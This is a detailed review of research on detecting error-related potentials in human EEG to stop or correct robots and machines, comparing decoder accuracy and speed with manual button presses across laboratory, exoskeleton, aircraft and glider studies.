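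It would be easier to train a decoder once, on a simple task, and reuse it. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) tested this with 11 people. A square appeared on a screen, and the volunteer pressed the arrow key that matched its position. Then either a cursor moved or a small humanoid robot turned its head, towards the square or away from it. The timing was the same in both versions.

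Researchers often compare decoders by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the TPR against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | AUC |
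|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | 90.6% | 87.3% | 92.2% | 0.95 |
| Robot | Robot | 69.0% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 0.73 |
| Cursor | Robot | 68.3% | 34.9% | 86.4% | 0.68 |
| Robot | Cursor | 73.1% | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0.78 |

The robot's errors were harder to decode than the cursor's, even with a decoder trained on the robot. Ehrlich and Cheng suggest this is because a turning head is visually more complex than a moving square. Reusing the cursor decoder on the robot nearly halved the TPR, so the decoder missed about two errors in three. Accuracy hardly changed, because roughly two-thirds of the robot's actions were correct and the decoder now classified most of them as correct.

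The AUC fell much less, from 0.73 to 0.68. The cursor decoder still ranked the robot's errors above its correct actions nearly as well as the robot's own decoder did, and much of the loss came from a misplaced threshold. A few trials with the robot might be enough to reset it. The decoder trained on the robot also lost accuracy on the cursor, but it did not become lopsided. Ehrlich and Cheng advise recalibrating a decoder before reusing it on a new task.

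Reusing a decoder worked better for people whose average responses to the two tasks were similar (for the cursor decoder on the robot, similarity had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy). *Choice of training data for classifier transfer in error related potentials* (2015) exploits this kind of similarity. Its decoder transferred better between two types of ErrP with a window of 160–600 ms than with one of 160–800 ms, because the shorter window covered only the part of the waveform that the two types shared.

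If a decoder trained on some people worked on others, new supervisors would not have to calibrate it. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025) strapped volunteers into a robotic frame that moved their arms when they imagined reaching. Sometimes the frame stopped midway or moved when the person was imagining rest. The researchers trained a decoder to detect these errors using data from seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. The average AUC was 0.77, meaning that a random error scored higher than a random correct trial from the same person about 77% of the time. Adjusting for differences between people raised the average to 0.78, but the gain was not statistically significant.

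This result looks encouraging for a decoder with no personal calibration, but it came from only 137 errors, and the analysis ran after the experiment and used a non-causal filter. Kumar and colleagues also discarded 36% of the recordings because of eye movements or excessive voltages, but a live veto would still have to handle those moments.

In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants with a spinal cord injury*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested a decoder built from able-bodied people's EEG live on new volunteers, without a calibration session. According to *Feel Your Reach*, a later summary of the work, the volunteers were eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without. The injured group's responses varied more in shape and were weaker on average. In both groups, the people who showed a clear ErrP had detection rates above chance.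 A ready-made decoder can therefore work, but an employer or clinic would have to check that it works for each person before relying on it.

### Neural networks and pretrained models

Engineers chose the filters and features in the decoders above, but a neural network can learn many of them from the data. EEGNet, a small network common in this field, first learns filters over time, which select particular rhythms, and then weights for combining electrodes. These roughly correspond to the band-pass filter and the xDAWN sums in the Baxter decoder. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes an EEGNet decoder that was trained on EEG from eleven people watching a robot and then classified the EEG of a twelfth.

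More flexible networks need more examples, which are scarce. Researchers have tried to address this shortage with pretraining. A large network first learns from thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, usually by filling in hidden stretches or predicting what comes next. Engineers then adjust it with a small amount of labelled data from the target task. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 pretrained models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks. The pretrained models did better on most tasks. Models with more parameters were not consistently better, but more pretraining data helped when the design stayed the same.

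Pretraining has helped less with brief evoked responses. Wang, Kang and colleagues (*Benchmarking ERP Analysis*, 2026) compared hand-made features, ordinary neural networks and pretrained models on 12 sets of these responses, and found that the pretrained models could do worse than the ordinary networks.

*NeurDuo-EEG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on errors. One of its tests used recordings of people who were spelling with a brain-computer interface and saw whether it had picked the right letter. A simple linear method reached an AUC of 0.623. Six existing pretrained models ranged from 0.496, no better than guessing, to 0.604. One of them, whose pretraining had included this dataset, reached 0.546. The smallest version of the new model, NeurDuo, had the best score, 0.636, but its lead over the linear method is smaller than the standard deviation across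 repeated runs of either (0.014 and 0.019).

NeurDuo is causal and needs only 5–9 ms to process each new chunk of EEG, so it could run live. But its chunks are half a second long, so in continuous use it could add up to half a second to the delay. By comparison, the decoder of Lopes-Dias and colleagues updates every 18 ms.

Coarse time steps may also explain some of the poor results. In *ERP-FM*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 1.5 million single responses from 3,696 people. It had the best average rank of 18 methods on 12 test datasets. The model worked better when it divided the EEG into quarter-second or half-second pieces than when it used one-second pieces, as several earlier models do. An entire ErrP fits into one second, so a model that compresses each second into a single unit may lose the order of the peaks. This is promising for error detection, but none of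 the 12 test datasets involved a person watching a machine make a mistake.

By late 2026, pretraining had not made a large difference to the detection of machine errors. Noise in single trials may account for much of the limit on accuracy, because a better network can't recover a response that is barely present in the recording.

### Eyes, muscles and button presses

High accuracy shows only that a decoder has found some difference between recordings of errors and recordings of correct actions. That difference may come from something other than an ErrP.

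The eyes are one possible source of the signal a decoder detects. The front and back of each eyeball differ in electric charge, so eye movements and blinks change the voltage across the scalp, often by more than an ErrP does. If people glance at a robot arm at a regular delay after it goes the wrong way, a decoder could learn to detect the glance. It would then respond to any similar glance, even if the person thought the robot had done nothing wrong.

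To limit interference from the eyes, Lopes-Dias and colleagues recorded deliberate eye movements and blinks before the experiment. They used three electrodes around the eyes to learn how the resulting signals spread over the scalp, then subtracted those signals from the EEG. They also told volunteers to keep looking at the target throughout each trial, which a working supervisor could hardly do because the job involves looking around.

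Muscles in the jaw, forehead and neck also produce voltages, mostly at higher frequencies than the ErrP. A filter that cuts off above 10 Hz removes most of this activity, while the Baxter decoder's 1–80 Hz filter keeps much more of it. That decoder reduced muscle interference mainly by using electrodes near the top of the head.

Movements raise a further problem because the brain activity that prepares and controls them also appears in the EEG. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 12 people watch a figure move through a maze. An arrow showed the recommended direction at each junction, sometimes with tones or vibrations that agreed or conflicted with what the figure did. The volunteers pressed a button whenever the figure did not follow the arrow. With one electrode and a modified EEGNet, the researchers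 classified between 82% and 91% of trials correctly, depending on the tones and vibrations.

In Liu and colleagues' study, only the error trials included a button press. The researchers aligned those trials to the press and the correct trials to the moment the figure reached the junction, so the network may have learned to distinguish a press from no press, or one moment in the task from another. They found that the difference between the two kinds of trial was strongest over the front and middle of the scalp, as in an ErrP, and not on one side, as they would expect from a hand movement. They acknowledge that this does not exclude a contribution from movement, but argue that movement alone would not explain why accuracy fell when the tones or vibrations conflicted with the figure's action. That argument is weak, because conflicting signals could also make people press later or less consistently.

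Aligning the EEG to the button press is a problem for a veto even if the network did detect an ErrP. A live system would have to wait for the press to know which stretch of EEG to examine, and by then the person would already have reported the error.

The two experiments with continuous control have a milder form of the same imbalance. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment, the arm stopped and rose in error trials, and nothing comparable happened in correct ones. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the frame suddenly started or stopped only in error trials. A decoder could succeed in both experiments by detecting the brain's response to any abrupt change. Ehrlich and Cheng's task avoids this because in every trial the volunteer pressed a key and the cursor or robot moved, and only the direction was right or wrong.

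## What happened when brain signals were used to stop or correct machines?

Controlling a machine is a harder test for a decoder than classifying recordings after an experiment. The decoder has to classify brain signals during the action, its output changes what the machine does, and the person sees the result and reacts to it, forming a closed loop. Only a few groups have built closed loops for ErrPs, mostly with small numbers of volunteers and with errors that the experimenters planned in advance.

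### Switching a robot's choice

In the two-object experiment by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, a volunteer sat half a metre from the robot Baxter, with curtains around the test area to limit distractions. One of two lights showed which object was correct. The arm first moved sideways, revealing its choice, which the software made correct about 70% of the time. If the computer then detected an ErrP, the arm switched to the other object and the face on Baxter's screen changed from neutral to embarrassed.

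Five people took part in this live version, but the researchers excluded one who had been meditating during the task. They later retrained and tested the decoder on each remaining person's whole session of about 190 trials, and it classified 64.2% of trials correctly. To estimate chance accuracy, they shuffled the labels marking trials as errors or correct choices and got 56.5%. The decoder did worse live because it could learn only from the blocks already completed.

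Another seven people watched Baxter with the decoder switched off, knowing that their EEG had no effect. In most of these sessions, Baxter chose wrongly half the time. Classification accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 58.9% by chance, so having control over Baxter did not make the response to its first movement noticeably easier to detect.

The gap of about eight points between 64.2% and 56.5% suggests that the EEG contained some information about Baxter's errors, but it doesn't mean that the detector helped. Baxter had only two objects to choose from, so a correct classification always led to the right object and a mistaken one to the wrong object. With 64% accuracy, Baxter would have reached the right object in 64% of trials, compared with about 70% without the detector.

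The threshold explains part of this because it favoured catching errors over avoiding unwanted switches. A stricter threshold would have brought the result back towards 70%, but could hardly have raised it much further because the AUC was only 0.65. The experiment showed that an untrained person's ErrPs could redirect a robot in real time after nine minutes of calibration, but not that this reduced the robot's mistakes.

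### When the robot misreads the person

The closed loop also produced a new kind of error, in which the detector misreads the volunteer's brain signals and the robot acts on the misreading. If Baxter starts towards the right object and the detector wrongly reports an ErrP, the arm turns to the wrong one. The arm also ends up at the wrong object if it starts towards it and the detector misses the ErrP. The volunteer's brain responds to seeing either mistake with a secondary ErrP.

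After a mistaken switch, the average secondary ErrP was about twice as large as the response to Baxter's first error, and its shape varied less from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attribute this to engagement, since the volunteers knew the robot was supposed to obey them. Surprise may also have contributed, because Baxter's first choice was wrong in nearly a third of trials, but volunteers had little reason to expect it to abandon a correct choice.

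The researchers tested how well a decoder could detect secondary ErrPs, again using the recordings afterwards.

| Response to be detected | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| ErrP after Baxter's first movement | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| Secondary ErrP, all trials | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Secondary ErrP, first choice right | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Secondary ErrP, first choice wrong | 83.5% | 73.2% |

The 86.5% figure is probably too optimistic for a working system because it applies only to trials in which Baxter's first choice was right, and a live system could not identify those trials. The 74.0% figure for all trials is a better guide.

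The higher figure may also reflect the brain's response to Baxter's movement or face rather than to the error. When Baxter's first choice was right, a secondary error always came with a change of direction and an embarrassed face, and a correct continuation came with neither, so a decoder could do well without detecting the error itself. When the first choice was wrong, the pattern was reversed, because the error was that the arm failed to turn. Combining the two kinds of trial removes this shortcut, which may be one reason accuracy fell to 74.0%.

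Even 74.0% is clearly better than the result for the first movement, and more precise timing might improve it. The switch under Baxter's arm timed only the first movement, so the researchers had to use a typical delay, measured over many trials, for the second. They proposed using the secondary ErrP to change the robot's course again, but did not try this live. This second change could correct a mistaken first one, but only after the arm had started moving the wrong way.

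### Halting the arm and choosing by hand

In the drilling experiment by DelPreto and colleagues, a mistaken detection did less harm, because an ErrP only halted the arm. The volunteer then flicked a wrist to move a light left or right among the three targets. The robot accepted a target after 3.5 seconds without another gesture. If the detector missed an error, the volunteer could still stop the arm with a gesture at any later point in its reach.

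Seven people completed about 1,050 trials, not counting those in which they said they had been distracted. Baxter's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and after the interventions the drill reached the right target in 97.3%.

This is the best-known success in the field, but the brain signal contributed little to it. Achanccaray and colleagues put the ErrP detector's accuracy at around 54%. (Their review says two participants were tested, but all seven volunteers used the detector.) DelPreto and colleagues report that it did about equally well on errors and on correct choices, so its true positive and true negative rates must both have been close to 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

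With both rates at 54%, in a hundred trials the detector would halt the arm after roughly 16 of the 30 wrong choices and 32 of the 70 correct ones, so two in three halts would be false. To reach the final result, the volunteers must have caught at least 11 of the 14 errors the detector missed by using gestures alone. They also needed gestures to pick the right target after each of the 16 errors it caught.

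The researchers did not test gestures alone, so the exact contribution of the ErrPs is unknown. But volunteers who could use gestures to correct most of the errors the ErrP detector missed could presumably have corrected most of the others the same way. So nearly all of the improvement from 69.5% to 97.3% probably came from the gestures.

The ErrPs did not obviously save time either. Trials in which the detector halted the arm and the volunteer then chose a new target took 8.2 seconds longer on average than trials with no intervention. When the detector found nothing and the volunteer stopped the arm by gesture, trials took 5.6 seconds longer. These times cover the whole trial, so they don't show which method stopped the arm sooner. The researchers had also told volunteers not to gesture during the 800 ms of EEG collection, because the movement would have disturbed the recording.

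The gesture detector also made errors, recognising 73.8% of all 573 gestures (85.2% of rightward ones and 65.8% of leftward ones), according to a poster by DelPreto and colleagues. Most misses came when someone made several gestures in quick succession. But a person who sees that a gesture has failed can repeat it, which is not possible with an involuntary brain response. False detections were rare, with 17 in about five hours. At the rates estimated above, the ErrP detector would have produced more than 17 false detections in a single block of 40 trials if the robot had chosen correctly every time.

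DelPreto and colleagues wanted new users to be able to operate the system immediately, so they trained the ErrP detector on recordings from a few earlier volunteers and never adjusted it. They attribute its poor performance to this small training set. The detector had done better on earlier recordings, where its two neural networks had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69, and averaging their outputs raised the AUC to about 0.73. A detector with that AUC can normally classify about two-thirds of errors and two-thirds of correct choices properly. The drop to 54% in live use shows that a detector's performance on old recordings may not predict its live results.

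### Detection at any moment

Lopes-Dias and colleagues reported the strongest live result for continuous detection, using a robot arm that volunteers steered by hand. After calibration, each of the 15 volunteers completed 120 live trials, 36 of them with an error. For the average volunteer, the detector caught 70% of the errors (about 25 of 36) and raised a false alarm in 13.2% of the correct trials (about 11 of 84).

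These rates are much better than the drilling system's, though the conditions were easier in some ways. The detector had calibration data from each person, and the error was always the same abrupt event. The volunteers also controlled the arm themselves, so they felt the loss of control as well as seeing it.

In the live test, a detection counted as correct if it came at any time after the error, as long as there had been none earlier in that trial. The researchers had required a detection within 1.5 seconds during calibration, but they relaxed this limit for the live test to allow for secondary ErrPs. Every volunteer had a main cluster of detections within one second of the error, so most of the successes were probably prompt. A few volunteers also had a later cluster. These detections may have come from secondary ErrPs, or the detector may have mistaken a response to the arm starting to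 move again for an ErrP.

The planned error had already stopped this robot, and detecting the brain signal only gave control back to the volunteer. The experiment therefore tested whether a brain signal could trigger a correction, but not whether it could stop a machine in time.

The volunteers also never experienced a false alarm. When the detector reported an ErrP in a correct trial, the computer recorded the mistake but let the arm carry on, because the researchers did not want to interrupt the experiment. In a working system, the arm would have halted for no apparent reason in about one in eight correct trials. Each halt would itself be a robot error and could provoke a secondary ErrP that the detector would have to interpret. Frequent halts might also lead people to expect them or to give up on the system.

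Lopes-Dias and colleagues suggest that seeing false alarms might help people learn to adapt. They also note that the average error response was larger in the live trials than during calibration, with a main positive peak of 10.7 microvolts instead of 8.5, perhaps because seeing the system respond made people more engaged. But the volunteers saw only the detector's successes and misses, so the experiment cannot show how a person's brain would respond after a series of unnecessary stops.

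*Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures by Monitoring Operator's Brain Activity*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes a system closer to a veto. The system continuously scanned the operator's EEG and halted a simulated robot when it detected an error-related potential (ErrP). Ten people tested it live with a consumer-grade EEG device. The true positive rate averaged 53%, though it was 70% or higher for some people, and the true negative rate averaged 98%.

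This detector missed more errors than Lopes-Dias and colleagues' but seems to have been much less prone to false alarms. That comparison depends on how each TNR was calculated. Wrongly halting 2% of complete robot actions would be tolerable in many settings, but wrongly reporting an error in 2% of short stretches of EEG, checked several times a second, would halt the robot every few seconds.

### Emergencies and exoskeletons

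Most of these robots made harmless mistakes, such as choosing the wrong object. Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, looked at events that might call for an emergency stop. In their assembly task, a UR10 industrial robot arm sometimes crushed a part, dropped it or moved unexpectedly. Volunteers wore a mobile 14-electrode EEG headset.

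Achanccaray and colleagues got their best results with a 250 ms window, less than a third as long as the Baxter systems used. If that also worked in real time, it would remove a large part of the delay. But the researchers ran the detector on recordings afterwards, so no brain signal stopped the arm. A crushed or dropped part is also sudden and may be noisy, so the detector may have responded to the volunteers being startled. Detecting startle could still be useful for an emergency stop, but it would not help with a quiet mistake. The volunteers had never worked with robots, and an experienced operator's brain might respond differently.

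In *Characterization of error-related potentials during the command of a lower-limb exoskeleton*, Soriano-Segura and colleagues (2025) studied ErrPs in people wearing the machine that made the errors, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. They aim to let patients start and stop it by imagining the movement, and to use ErrPs to cancel commands that the computer has misread. Nine healthy people took part, six in an experiment on starting to walk and six in one on stopping, with three in both.

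In the stopping experiment, volunteers walked with crutches along a path marked into two-metre zones, with an assistant behind them for balance. They were told to relax and keep walking in some zones and to imagine stopping in others. Wristbands vibrated for two seconds to signal that the frame was about to stop. In 30% of the walking zones, they vibrated even though the person wanted to keep walking. The researchers had fixed the sequence beforehand, so the volunteers' brain activity did not control the frame.

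The warning gives the method an advantage over the robot experiments because the detector could have cancelled a mistaken stop before the frame carried it out. The detector used 1.5 seconds of EEG from the start of the vibration, and collecting and processing the data added less than 200 ms. However, the warning also delays every stop by two seconds, including those the wearer wants.

When the researchers analysed the recordings, a neural network caught 94.5% of the unwanted stops and wrongly flagged 18.5% of the wanted ones. The rate of wrong flags ranged from zero for one person to 38.9% for another. The results for starting to walk were similar, at 95.2% and 14.4%. These are among the highest detection rates for any machine error, but it is unclear what the network detected in the stopping experiment, because unwanted stops always came while the person was relaxing and wanted stops always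 came while the person was imagining a movement.

Imagining a movement changes the brain's rhythms, mostly at frequencies above the range in which ErrPs are strongest. The network may have learned to distinguish relaxing from imagining. Soriano-Segura and colleagues found that it made more false detections when they filtered out everything above 10 Hz. This fits that explanation, but higher frequencies could carry other useful information. An experiment in which some unwanted stops came during imagined movement would help settle the question.

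### Cars and aircraft

Little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who detected ErrPs in real time while people drove a real car. This suggests that the signal can be detected despite the movement and distraction of driving, at least to some extent. But the detections did not change what the car did, so the experiment did not test a veto.

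McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, recorded EEG from nine commercial pilots in a light aircraft. Another pilot flew while each volunteer did tasks on a tablet, such as classifying targets on the ground and acknowledging warnings. The researchers compared recordings made on the ground, in level flight and in spirals at twice the force of gravity.

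A decoder distinguished pilots' errors from other moments with 87.8% accuracy in the air, compared with 89.2% on the ground. Its accuracy was only about two points lower in spirals than in level flight. It still reached 86.8% when the researchers trained it on eight of the pilots and tested it on the ninth. Evidently, vibration and electrical interference in a small aircraft don't necessarily make an EEG recording unusable.

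This is weaker evidence for detecting ErrPs, and it isn't direct evidence about machine errors, because the mistakes were the pilots' own. The tablet also logged an error whenever a pilot failed to acknowledge a warning within five seconds, even if the pilot was unaware of it, so some logged errors may have produced no ErrP. Pilots made more errors when the tasks were harder, so the decoder may have relied partly on signs of high workload. The decoder also had an easier task than it would in a live system, because the researchers gave it equal numbers of error and error-free moments to classify after the flights.

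### How typical are these results?

Of the 13 articles covered in a May 2026 review by Achanccaray and colleagues, only the drilling experiment used ErrPs to halt a real robot live. Most of the other live systems used them to teach or adapt a robot. Work on this use has continued, for example in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), where the feedback was simulated from 12 people's recordings. The table shows the studies for which the review gives an accuracy.

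| Task | Use of the ErrP | Detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot choosing where to drill | Halt the arm | Live | About 54% |
| Robot arm learning a route | Change the reward it learns from | Live | 59–60% |
| Simulated wheelchair | Plan a new route | Afterwards | 78.6% |
| Guessing game with a humanoid robot | Adapt the robot's behaviour | Live | About 82% |
| Robot arm learning what gestures mean | Supply the reward it learns from | Live | About 87% |

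In the review's range of 54% to 87.2%, the lowest figure comes from a system that stopped a robot and the highest from one that taught a robot. Someone who reads only the highest figure would therefore get too favourable an impression of what ErrPs have achieved as a veto. The gap doesn't show that stopping is inherently harder to do with ErrPs, because the drilling detector had no calibration data from its users and the tasks differed in how obvious the errors were.

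In most of these studies, researchers planned errors in 20–35% of trials. A detector that never reported an error would therefore have been right in 65–80% of trials, more often than the drilling and route-learning detectors were.

The wheelchair studies are the closest in the review to steering a vehicle with ErrPs. The user chose a destination in a simulated building, and the software planned the route. If the wheelchair came too close to an obstacle and the user's brain produced an ErrP, the software planned another route. A follow-up experiment did this live and compared it with a more deliberate method based on the brain's response to flickering lights. People completed more of the task with ErrPs but were less engaged, which could weaken their ErrPs in a long session.

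### A project at Oklahoma State University

A newer project would combine ErrPs with fixed safety rules. Oklahoma State University's March 2026 announcement, *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making*, describes work led by the engineer Hemanth Manjunatha on remotely controlled robots, intended for uses including dismantling nuclear sites and inspecting deep-sea equipment. The robot would slow down, stop or hand control back to the operator when it detected an ErrP.

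The choice of responses could reduce the harm from false alarms, because slowing down briefly is less disruptive than abandoning a task. The group also plans to pretrain its decoder on many people's EEG and then adjust it to each new user, which might avoid the long calibration that Lopes-Dias and colleagues needed. It is using simulated robots to train the control software and intends to release its data, models and code.

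The safety rules use Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for stating how a system must behave over time. A rule might require a robot arm to stay at least half a metre from a person at all times, or to slow down within one second of entering an area. Software can check a planned movement against these rules without any brain signal, so they would still apply when the decoder missed an ErrP. But any guarantee would cover only the rules the engineers had written. It would not ensure that the decoder had interpreted the operator's brain signals correctly, and ErrPs would matter most for mistakes that no rule covered.

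The announcement describes what the system is meant to do but gives no detection rates, stopping times or number of participants. The group does not appear to have published results by late 2026, so it is unclear whether the combination works better than the earlier systems.

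## Is the brain signal faster than a button press?

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggest that people supervising factory robots from a distance could one day tell them to stop "instantaneously", without pushing a button. This is plausible because a person pressing a button has to see the mistake, recognise it, decide to act and move a finger, whereas the ErrP begins around the time of recognition. In the two-object experiment with Baxter, the ErrP's negative peak came about 250 ms after the arm began to move. Most people take longer than that to press a button when a machine does something wrong.

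But 250 ms is when the signal peaks, and a machine can't act on it until much later.

### Adding up the delay

The time between a machine's mistake and its halt has five parts:

delay = perception + remaining EEG + computing + transmission + stopping

Perception here means the time until the ErrP appears, and remaining EEG is the signal the computer still has to record after that. *Human in the collaborative loop*, a 2024 paper on factory robots, lists similar delays and warns that together they could be a risk in a critical system. It says a complete ErrP is detected around 500 ms after the error.

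For a button, the sum is shorter:

delay = reaction time + transmission + stopping

If the button and the EEG computer connect to the machine in the same way, the last two parts are the same for both, so the ErrP is faster only if perception, the remaining EEG and computing together take less time than the person's reaction. For Baxter, the times add up as follows:

| Step | Time taken | Time since the arm moved |
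|---|---|---|
| The ErrP reaches its negative peak | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| The computer collects the rest of its 800 ms of EEG | 550 ms | 800 ms |
| The computer decides | 10–30 ms | 810–830 ms |
| The result reaches Baxter and the arm responds | Not reported | Probably about 1 second |

The last row is an estimate. The EEG computer sends its decision to a small circuit board, which alerts the computer running the experiment, which then gives Baxter a new path. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues do not report how long this takes. Lopes-Dias and colleagues measured a similar delay with a different robot arm, which began to move 210 ms after the software triggered an error. The delay was 225 ms in their later study with spinal cord injury patients. If Baxter responds about as quickly, its arm would change course roughly a second after the mistake began.

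### How quickly people respond by hand

Kim and Kirchner asked the eight people wearing their powered arm brace to press a button with their free hand whenever the brace pushed the wrong way. Median response times ranged from 608 ms for the fastest person to 910 ms for the slowest, and averaged 746 ms. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023), which describes the same recordings, gives a median of 720 ms across all responses.

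Baxter's system, with its decision at 810–830 ms, would have been slower than five of these eight people, about level with a sixth and faster than the other two. The comparison is rough because the volunteers felt the error instead of seeing it. It does show one possible advantage of a time-locked decoder: its delay hardly varies, while people's response times vary from person to person and from one error to the next.

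The volunteers were also accurate, missing only 9 of 480 errors and responding 5 times when there had been none. Kim and Kirchner's decoder caught 95.9% of the errors, excluding the nine that the volunteers missed. But it used EEG from up to a second after each error, so in live use its output would normally have come about a quarter of a second after the button press.

The press usually fell inside that one-second recording, so the decoder could have been detecting brain activity related to the hand movement. To test this, one volunteer repeated the experiment on another day without pressing anything. A decoder trained and tested on those recordings caught 98.6% of the errors, the same as with the button. For this person at least, the decoder could detect errors from the EEG without a press. A decoder with a shorter window might have been faster than the hand, but Kim and Kirchner did not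 design theirs for speed.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* that ErrPs are better than key presses for accuracy, speed and comfort. To test key presses, they had anonymous online workers watch a program move through a maze and press one key after a correct move and another after a wrong one. When the program moved every 1.5 seconds, the workers took 539 ms on average to mark a wrong move. The researchers' EEG decoder needed 800 ms of EEG after each move, so the key press was faster.

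Xu and colleagues make a stronger case on accuracy. The workers correctly marked only 53.4% of the wrong moves, even after the researchers excluded people who responded to fewer than half of all moves. But the EEG results came from five volunteers in a laboratory, who were probably more attentive than anonymous workers at home. Marking every move is also harder than pressing a stop button when something goes wrong.

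When the program moved every half second, the workers marked only 21.6% of the wrong moves correctly, and some of their presses were probably late responses to the previous move, so their average time of 203 ms to mark a wrong move is weak evidence that a button press is much faster than any ErrP decoder. In the slower version, which is more informative, people took 364 ms to mark a correct move, 175 ms less than for a wrong one. Reaction times to expected events may therefore underestimate how long a supervisor takes to respond to a mistake.

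### A direct comparison in a virtual glider

*EEG-based Error Detection can Challenge Human Reaction Time* (Wimmer, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence that EEG can be faster than a hand response. Nineteen volunteers each sat in the cockpit of a real but stationary glider, wearing an electrode cap and a virtual-reality headset. They used the control stick to steer through rings that appeared about every four seconds.

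An error occurred before 30% of the rings. Sometimes the ring jumped to one side. At other times the glider suddenly turned, either while it was flying straight towards a ring or while the volunteer was steering. The researchers wanted to measure natural behaviour, so they did not tell the volunteers how to react. Ten volunteers tried to correct the errors and nine did not, so the comparison covers only those ten.

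The researchers timed each reaction from the start of the error to the first unusually fast sideways movement of the stick. They ran several decoders on the recorded EEG, some trained only on other people's recordings and some on the person's own. The table shows average times, with the share of errors each decoder caught in brackets.

| Error | Stick movement | Decoder trained on other people | Personal decoder |
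|---|---|---|---|
| Ring jumps | 414 ms | 368 ms (70%) | 375 ms (85%) |
| Glider turns while flying straight | 427 ms | 361 ms (60%) | 384 ms (73%) |
| Glider turns while the person is steering | 419 ms | 345 ms (52%) | 385 ms (66%) |

The EEG was faster in every case, by 34–43 ms with personal decoders and 46–74 ms with those trained on other people. All the differences were statistically significant. A third version, trained on other people but with settings chosen for each person, had detection times of 372–376 ms.

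These decoders were much faster than Baxter's mainly because they used shorter windows of EEG, 260 ms instead of 800 ms. They were trained on EEG from 140 to 400 ms after an error.

The average brain responses suggest why the gain was not larger. The negative peak came 235–265 ms after the error, 154–179 ms before the average stick movement. A decoder that used only the EEG up to this peak could have gained that much time. But the peak was less than half a microvolt deep, far too small to detect reliably in a single recording. The positive peak that followed was clearer, at 1–4 microvolts depending on the type of error, but it came 315–390 ms after the error, so waiting for it loses most of that time.

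### Would the gain survive in live use?

Wimmer and colleagues ran their decoders after the experiment, so the detection times leave out computing and transmission. They also used zero-phase filters, which rely on later EEG and so avoid the delay of a live filter. With a live fourth-order Butterworth filter, the type they used, the 10 Hz upper limit alone would probably delay slow waves by about 2.6 / (2π × 10) seconds, or 42 ms. That is about as large as the personal decoders' whole gain. Retraining the decoders on EEG from a live filter might recover some of the lost time, but these results don't show how much.

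The rules for counting responses also favoured the decoders. A detection counted if it came 100–600 ms after the error, and a stick movement if it came 200–700 ms after it. Detections and movements at random moments within these limits would have averaged 350 and 450 ms, so the EEG would have appeared 100 ms faster even if it contained no information about the error.

The actual detections were not random, since the personal decoders caught most errors and raised fairly few false alarms. But chance may explain part of the largest gain, 74 ms. It came from the least accurate decoder, which caught 52% of the errors and also reported an error in about 41% of the correct trials. A decoder that reports errors this often will sometimes, by luck, report one very soon after a real error.

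The averages also leave out every error that the decoder missed. The ten volunteers reacted to 78% of the errors, and their personal decoders caught 66–85%, depending on the type of error. So the EEG was not clearly more reliable than their manual reactions. A system without a button would not stop when the decoder missed an error.

However, the volunteers already had a hand on the stick, so the EEG's lead would be larger over a supervisor who first had to reach for a button. It would be smaller over one who had a thumb on the button and had been told to press it as soon as anything went wrong, because the volunteers had no such instructions and had to choose a direction as well as decide to move.

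A further gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not test any decoder on the nine people who did not correct the errors, though they used those people's data to train decoders for others. If a decoder could detect errors from these nine people's EEG, it would provide information that their hands did not.

### Emergency braking

Research on driving has found a larger gain, but with a different brain signal. In 2011, Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin published a driving-simulator experiment in which a computer tried to recognise emergency braking before the driver pressed the pedal. According to Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, drivers took 660 ms on average to brake. The computer, using 64 scalp electrodes and sensors on the lower leg muscles, could recognise their intention about 130 ms (roughly 20%) sooner.

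The 130 ms gain comes from EEG and muscle signals together, so it is not all due to the brain signal, although the EEG alone gave an earlier warning than the muscle sensors alone. Part of the gain also comes from the time a driver takes to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake, because the sensors can detect the response before that movement is complete. A supervisor with a finger already on a stop button has much less movement to make, so there would be less time to save.

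The signal reflects the driver's visual system registering a possible hazard, other brain areas evaluating it, and the motor system preparing to move the right leg. It is not an ErrP, because it can occur when neither the driver nor the car has made a mistake, and because it includes preparation for a particular movement. The experiment therefore shows that EEG can reveal a response before the person completes it, but not that an ErrP could stop a machine sooner than a button press could.

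The ten volunteers in the glider comparison were about to move the stick, and the brain prepares a movement before it begins. Their personal decoders may have picked up some of this preparation along with the ErrP. If so, the decoders might be slower or less accurate with a supervisor who only watches.

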